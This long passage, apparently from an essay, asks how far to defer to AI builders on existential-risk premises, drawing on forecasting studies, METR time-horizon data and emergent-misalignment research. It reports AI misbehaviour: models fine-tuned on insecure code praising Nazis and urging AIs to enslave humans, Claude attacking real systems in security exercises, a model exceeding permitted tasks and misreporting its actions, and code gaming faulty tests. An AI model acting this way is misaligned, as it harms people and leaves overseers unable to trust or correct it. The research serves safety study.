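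Englander and Ngo relied on their own judgment, but Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to sort arguments systematically in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to break down what guests on almost 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI, and divided the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causes, and values. Then they compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk to look for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

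Causes and forecasts made up 39% of the premises but about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Present facts also made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, and values made up 11%. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a catastrophic failure.

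The guests on one podcast, which tends towards science and technology, are not a fair sample of experts. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some disagreements about values. The finding still matters for partial deference because builders' strongest evidence is about present systems, and fewer than one in five of the root disagreements are about present facts.

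Knowing the type of a claim isn't enough to decide whom to ask. "Regulation would keep unsafe systems off the market" and "more training makes a model's behaviour easier to predict" are both causal claims, but judging the first takes a lawyer or political scientist, and judging the second takes an engineer.

### Sorting Carlsmith's six premises

The table divides each of Carlsmith's premises into smaller questions and suggests who has evidence on them. Each question assumes that the earlier premises are true.

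| Premise (by 2070) | Questions inside it | Kind of question | Who has evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Can anyone build them? Can anyone pay for them? | Technical and economic forecasts | Builders on methods and computing needs; economists and chip and energy specialists on costs |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | Do they beat sets of specialised tools? Who wants them? | Technical, economic and strategic | Builders on the tools; economists, businesses and military analysts on demand |
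| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | Can training produce safe goals? Would anyone use the unsafe ones? | Technical, with a philosophical part about what a "goal" is; legal and economic | Builders, especially alignment researchers; lawyers, regulators and buyers of software |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | Do they behave differently outside testing? Do safeguards catch them? How far does damage spread? | Technical and economic | Builders; computer security specialists; economists who study disasters |
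| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Can people contain the problem? How capable are the systems? | Mostly political and military, partly technical | Specialists in war, government and emergencies; builders on capabilities |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | What would the AI systems do with the world? Would that future be worth having? | Mostly philosophical | Philosophers have arguments; nobody has observations |

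Builders have evidence on five of the six premises, but only on part of each. On the first premise, an engineer might estimate how much computing power an APS system would need, while an economist who can't judge that estimate might know whether any company or government would pay for that much computing power. The economist needs the engineer's estimate to answer, because the cost depends on it.

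Suppose the engineer gives an 80% chance that APS systems become technically possible by 2070. Carlsmith's 65% for the whole premise then implies about an 81% chance that they are affordable if possible. If the economist puts that chance at 50%, the premise falls to 40%, and Carlsmith's total falls from 5.1% to 3.2%. A listener who treated the whole premise as technical would have missed this drop, because the engineer would have guessed at the economic part.

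The last column covers only one of the four questions in the test, and the results for feedback and records are worse. None of these groups has a record on anything as distant as 2070. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, which is a reason for particular caution about the fifth premise. So for most of the table, deferring means relying on someone's evidence without proof that they can turn it into good probabilities.

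### The cost of asking only specialists

People often study a danger because it worries them, so assigning questions to specialists can select for worry as well as knowledge. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. Participants rated severity only for risks on which they said they had expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

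The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% if nobody took extra precautions. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the estimate was 21.5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" about their own areas. They add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They still chose specialists because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, but neither shows that someone has had feedback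 on their forecasts.

Participants also chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, including risks outside their areas. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for both concern and severity, but people's overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and 20th for severity. The comparison doesn't show whether specialists exaggerate, because concern and severity differ, and the order of the risks wouldn't change if every group of specialists exaggerated by the same amount. A direct test would require specialists and a random selection of the other participants to rate the same risks.

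Small overestimates compound when probabilities are multiplied together. If a different group of specialists answered each of Carlsmith's first five premises, and each answer was a tenth too high (so that 40% became 44%), the overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 8.3%.

One remedy follows from Hall's distinction. The listener can ask specialists for their evidence and reasons as well as their probabilities, then ask careful people outside the specialty for probabilities based on the same material. The outsiders may miss things a specialist would notice, so if the two sets of probabilities are far apart, she can ask the specialists which evidence the outsiders have undervalued.

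## Testing builders on whether scaling continues

Of the questions in Carlsmith's first premise, whether AI systems will keep improving comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill, and some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. If builders deserve deference on any question, they should deserve it on this one.

### The questions inside "scaling"

Scaling could stop for several unrelated reasons. Extra computing power might bring smaller gains, researchers might run out of ways to train models more efficiently, or chips, electricity or money might run short. Models might also keep scoring higher on tests without becoming much more useful. Builders can see some of these problems directly but have to guess at the others.

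| Question | What builders can observe | Who else has evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the returns to computing power hold? | Their own company's training runs, including unreleased models | People who test released models |
| Do algorithms keep improving? | Which ideas worked and which failed | Academics and hobbyists who train small models |
| Will chips and power be available? | Their own company's orders and shortages | Chip makers and energy specialists |
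| Will investors keep paying? | Their own company's sales | Investors and economists |
| Do test scores carry over to real work? | How often AI systems succeed at the company's own tasks | Other businesses that use them |

Companies see the returns to computing power before anyone else does. One measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Outsiders rarely get such figures, but in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its successive base models (models that have only been through pretraining) and proposed it as a way to track progress, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #197*).

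Outsiders can see some progress in algorithms. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain over 82 recorded improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An outsider who reads the record sees only the successes and can't tell which tricks still work on a large model.

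A builder's advantage is smaller on chips and power. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports their forecasts for the world's largest data centres, which had 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert expected 92 gigawatts, the median superforecaster 86 and the public 83. All three forecasts fall within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108, so specialist knowledge of AI made little difference.

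Money is similar, because an engineer can see her own company's share of the industry's revenue growth but not how long investors will stay patient. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In November 2026 the stock market fell so far that President Trump intervened, Zvi writes in *AI #196*, and nothing in an engineer's work would have warned her.

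It is harder to judge whether test scores carry over to real work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. A computer can check the answers to these tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks extremely unrealistic, partly because none involves working with other people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, but adds that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose results are hard to check.

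Builders have unusually good evidence on whether scaling continues because they use AI to build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

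Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to work out the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may come from how tasks are timed, since METR uses times for generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Even so, a builder who knew only the benchmark scores would have been far too optimistic about what agents could do in her own office. She has much less evidence on the separate question of how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

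### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four concerned AI results that surprised nearly everyone. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened:

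| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, giving what happened 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. These four outcomes are not independent, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, lies behind all of them. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence in the experts' favor. It is worth not much more than a single ratio of two to four, which is helpful but modest. Both groups also thought that what happened was unlikely.

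Another possible explanation is that people who work on a technology tend to believe in it, and AI happened to advance quickly. The climate questions fit this explanation. The experts expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

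Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so this doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the experts on AI in particular. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median didn't beat the trend rule either.

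None of this tests builders on their own. The Institute's domain experts on AI could be academics or policy researchers as well as engineers at frontier companies. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which covers the tournament's forecasts of spending on training, grouped AI specialists with other experts because so few specialists had answered. That mixed group expected spending to grow by 6% to 20% a year and the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, while Epoch AI's estimate was 34% to 91%. The few builders in the group may have expected much faster growth, but the published ranges don't separate their forecasts from the rest.

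Earlier contests ranked the groups differently. The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores in 2021, and again for 2023. Professional forecasters guessed too low and experts guessed lower still, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Steinhardt did well in the later round, when the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. This is one person and two results, but it suggests that averaging over specialists hides the skill of some of them.

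AI experts might be good at this kind of forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of AI researchers, points out that single breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular. AI experts could use similar regularities. But anyone can extend a trend on a graph, so a builder's forecast deserves extra weight only if she can tell when the trend is about to change.

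### Forecasts that have come due since

The Institute's panel made a newer set of forecasts in November and December 2025. One question asked for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel had forecast.

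The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the Institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the total. The problem set also changes over time, and models may score lower on later versions. The Institute will still count the result as at least 33%, so the forecast was wrong on the terms of the question, but a gap of a few problems is weak evidence about progress in general.

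Builders are again hard to separate from the other experts in the sample. The 277 experts in an earlier survey of the panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry, but also 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The median combines all their forecasts. The Institute does report that when experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually predict more progress, as they did in 2022.

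The panel may have missed by more on mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million award. A year later, Zvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof stands, it came 14 years before the date in the question.

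An informal poll at METR comes closer to a test of builders, because METR's staff test frontier systems, though they don't work for the companies that train them. In late 2025, when the longest measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, Nikola, a staff member, asked colleagues how long the record would be by the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Only 12 people answered the 16-hour question and 10 the 32-hour one, and about half were technical researchers. Nikola inferred a median a little above 20 hours. He also warned that METR might not have enough long tasks to report a number at all.

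Someone commenting on the poll asked whether this was far above the trend. That depends on the doubling time. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, horizons would reach about 10 hours by the end of 2026 if they doubled every seven months, and about 25 hours if they doubled every four. The staff predicted something close to the faster rate. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring, so the prediction was a good one, but an outsider who extended the faster trend would have done just as well.

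The exact hour estimates are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The staff's forecast about the rate of progress is therefore better evidence of skill than their forecast about the 16-hour mark. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) notes that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a system is reliable.

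Even people close to the measurements have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. She had adjusted upwards from the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she thought that her forecast was much too conservative and that the true figure would pass 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

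In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models kept improving exponentially on checkable work, but METR's researchers judged that none of the tests the models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A builder's good record of forecasting benchmarks does not necessarily extend to forecasts about research judgment.

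### What builders gain from being believed

Murphy and colleagues note that nearly all the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. The company heads know more about their systems, but their predictions also help them raise money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

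The public record of company leaders' predictions isn't reassuring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site is unsigned and picks the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably more extreme than what the same people would say in a careful survey. Still, the executives' misses were all too early, while expert panels have mostly been too late. Readers can adjust for this by moving a chief executive's date later and a panel's date earlier.

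Staff have given inflated numbers too. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers of this kind.

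But builders with an interest in the answer can still be right. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, where it had access to training data and unreleased models' scores and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's published figure was lower, at 1.7 times, because it left out the newest unreleased models. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

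This was almost an experiment separating an expert's information from her judgment, since METR gave careful outsiders a long look at what the insiders had seen. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's researchers moved towards the insiders' view after seeing the evidence, which suggests that the insiders' advantage was largely information.

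One reason for caution is that METR's headline number uses Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Another is that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top. The public has to take METR's word for what that evidence shows, which is better than taking Anthropic's. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

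Builders also make statements that go against their employers' interests. OpenAI published the tasks at which its agents usually fail. Its researchers also said that the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One believed he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last. A company worried about regulation has some reason to stress that people are still in charge, but these admissions make its product look weaker, so they probably deserve more weight than its boasts.

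### How many years ahead to trust them

Builders with long experience still disagree about where scaling leads. Amodei expects such rapid progress that in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. Amodei and LeCun also have different interests, since Amodei's company sells language models and LeCun has founded a company pursuing another method.

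The three mostly disagree about what current methods can eventually reach. LeCun can accept that next year's language model will score higher on a programming test and still think the approach will never produce human-level intelligence. They soon find out whether they were right about the test score, but they get no such feedback on the eventual limit. A listener who can't tell which of them is right about the limit can still use what builders know about next year's models.

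She should trust builders' forecasts of computing power and algorithms almost completely for about a year ahead. After visiting Anthropic, METR saw no limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times during the visit. On chips, electricity and investors, an engineer's opinion deserves about as much weight as any other well-informed person's.

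On the resolved tournament questions, which looked roughly two or three years ahead, AI specialists forecast AI better than generalists did but were still badly surprised. No study has separated builders from the other specialists. A sensible listener would average a builder's forecast with one based on a trend line. If the builder gives a 90% chance that a benchmark score will pass some level by 2028 and the trend suggests 60%, the listener might settle on 75%.

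Nobody has tested builders over longer periods. The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Forecasting benchmarks well also doesn't show that someone is right about catastrophe. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the short-range questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

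This limits how much an engineer's view of scaling can add to Carlsmith's first premise. Suppose an engineer sees an 80% chance that APS systems become technically possible by 2070, with 20% by the end of 2029 and 60% in the four decades after that. If they haven't arrived by the end of 2029, which she thinks is 80% likely, her chance that they come later is 60/80, or 75%. A listener might accept the 20% but put the later chance at 50%, having no reason to trust an engineer about the 2050s. The listener's total would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The listener might also lower the 20%, because builders' track record is on benchmark scores, and an APS system would have to work outside the benchmarks.

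## Testing builders on how training shapes goals

An engineer who can accurately predict next year's benchmark scores may not know how the system with those scores will behave. Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use, depends largely on whether developers can train a system not to seek power. Builders get quick feedback on some parts of that question and none on others.

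### What training does

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of the next word. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including the speech of malicious or foolish characters.

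Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. They also train it on feedback. The model writes answers, and people, another model or an automatic check score them. Training then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For example, a model that writes code might get a reward each time its code passes a set of tests.

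Developers choose what to reward rather than writing a goal into the model, and several ways of behaving can earn the same reward. A model that solves the user's problem and a model that does whatever passes the tests will look identical as long as the tests are good. When a test is faulty, the first model writes correct code and fails, while the second writes whatever the test accepts. Developers who have seen their model only on good tests can't tell which one they have trained.

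### Three questions about a trained model

People who argue about the goals of AI systems often mix up three questions. How does a model behave on tests? How will it behave when it is more capable, or in situations nobody has tested? Does it have goals at all?

Builders can measure behaviour on tests and repeat a measurement if someone doubts it. For untested situations, they have to extrapolate from those measurements.

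Whether a model has goals depends partly on what "goal" means. A chess program acts as if it wanted to win, and treating it that way helps predict its moves, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it wants anything. Philosophers have theories of what counts as a goal, and psychologists have long inferred goals in animals and infants, who can't explain themselves. Builders can look inside the model and rerun it under changed conditions, but they still have to interpret what they find.

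Anthropic corrected an interpretation of this kind in 2026. During security exercises, several versions of its model Claude had broken into real computer systems. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. In July the company said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed. Its staff had since rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They now think the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

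A listener worried about catastrophe can leave some of this to the philosophers, because a system that reliably acts as if it wanted power would be dangerous whether or not it really wanted it. But whether the system has a stable goal still affects her predictions. If it does, knowing the goal helps her predict what the system will do in a new situation. If it has only a collection of habits, a new situation might bring out any of them.

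### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues found by accident that training can affect a model's behaviour far beyond what the training examples cover. Evans runs Truthful AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw. The examples did not label the code as insecure.

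The models learned to write insecure code, as the team expected. They also praised Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested poisoning a husband to a user who was fed up with him. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked it for code.

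The team also trained comparison models to find the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, as did one trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for teaching purposes. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the intentions that the examples implied the assistant had seem to have mattered. The amount of data also mattered, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

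Other groups soon reproduced the effect with different data. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. Even harmless material can have some effect. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers from models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences, and in 4.5% from models fine-tuned on toilet humour.

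These rates depend heavily on the model and on the questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after. They scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a model that misbehaved 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards would score 40/80, or 0.5. Average scores ran from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another and showed no clear relationship with size, although the Truthful AI experiments had suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable. Training on insecure code, which caused the misalignment in the original experiment, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on that experiment's eight questions, but it did make the models more discriminatory, which those questions did not detect.

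*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as real but brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the cure depended largely on differences in answer length between the two datasets. When the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

Builders still disagree about why the effect happens. OpenAI's researchers think that a model learns many personas during pretraining, and that training on bad examples strengthens an immoral one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives a related explanation, that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving only on the narrow task, though a model can learn either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona explanation.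 Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to commercial systems. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that training on a single narrow dataset does not realistically represent full training, which mixes in many other kinds of data. An engineer could accept every result above and still doubt that a company would produce such a model by accident. But in these experiments, people who knew exactly what was in the training data did not foresee its effects.

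### Whether anyone saw it coming

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various results of the experiment, without telling them which had occurred. According to The Decoder, respondents rated the actual results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the statements against humanity. Withholding the results was sensible because people who already know a result tend to think they would have guessed it.

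*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls this a "pre-registered survey of experts" that failed to predict the result. Evans described it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as "a little survey". Both descriptions can be true, because pre-registered only means that the researchers recorded their plan before they collected answers. The Decoder's account gives neither the number of respondents nor any percentages, so we can't tell from it whether a few of them predicted the result. Surprise ratings are also hard to convert into probabilities, because one person might call a 15% chance highly surprising while another might reserve the phrase for 1%.

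A more serious limitation is that the survey asked about a result that had already surprised the team. If researchers correctly predicted the results of 49 out of 50 fine-tuning experiments, the one they got wrong would attract the most attention, and a survey about it would make them look incompetent. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts can badly misjudge a training run, but poor evidence of how often they do.

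To measure that, someone would have to ask about many training runs, including dull ones. Chen, Lee and colleagues did this in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), with AI systems as the forecasters. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a certain model on a certain dataset would significantly increase a certain failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the final test, the failure increased in about 22% of cases.

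Seventeen leading AI models read samples of the data and estimated the probability that the failure would appear. Their score was how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that split the problem into parts scored 0.80. In that system, an AI model rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and a simple formula combined those ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how the target model behaved before training.

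The formula mattered as well as the ratings. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did but gave poor probabilities. The model's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Answering 22% every time would have done better than the model, with an error of about 0.17.

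Nobody has published a similar test of human engineers. AI forecasters are an imperfect substitute, since an engineer may have watched hundreds of training runs. The questions also covered only small fine-tuning runs of about 1,000 examples, with misbehaviour measured by multiple-choice tests. Even so, the results suggest that predictions about training can improve with practice and good records, and that general cleverness is not enough.

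Li and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that emergent misalignment only looks mysterious and that a model's internal response to a question before training predicts how badly it will answer afterwards. The closer a question is to the training data in the original model's internal activity, the more evil the answer tends to be. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

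The figure of −0.73 makes prediction look easier than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out the noise, and reported the result from whichever layer of each model showed the strongest relationship. They also kept only questions that could plausibly get an evil answer. Most importantly, their method predicts which questions will draw the worst answers from a model that is already misaligned, but an engineer deciding whether to go ahead with a training run needs to know whether the run will make the model misaligned.

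### Fixing failures that a test can measure

Builders have a better record of repairing misbehaviour than of predicting it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and compliance with users who try to trick a model into harmful answers. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it.

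The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could keep trying for up to 48 hours. A method scored well only if it improved the model's results on all three to five tests for the failure it targeted, and the researchers rejected it if the model's general abilities clearly suffered. The researchers hid one test for each failure from the agents.

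For all ten failures, the method that did best on the agents' tests also improved results on the hidden test. The methods the researchers chose for further checks kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they also reduced the failure in open-ended conversations. This shows real skill, since the hidden tests make it unlikely that the agents had only tuned their methods to the tests they could see.

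The researchers also asked 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year to suggest methods, and gave them up to eight hours. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the people.

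Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. The 28 volunteers may not have been the strongest researchers in the field, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. The check on general abilities was loose, since a model could lose around 11 points and still pass. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

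The human results still show how well experienced researchers choose a method without feedback. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved all the tests and preserved the model's abilities. The agents also started with guesses, but they used their scores to decide which ones to abandon. Both results fit Kahneman and Klein's findings on fast, clear feedback. Without a test for a failure, neither people nor agents get feedback to learn from, and some of the failures that matter most for catastrophe may be ones nobody has seen yet.

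### When the tests come too late

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows both the value and the limits of testing at a leading company. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but abandoned the release in late September because the model did not meet the company's standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking.

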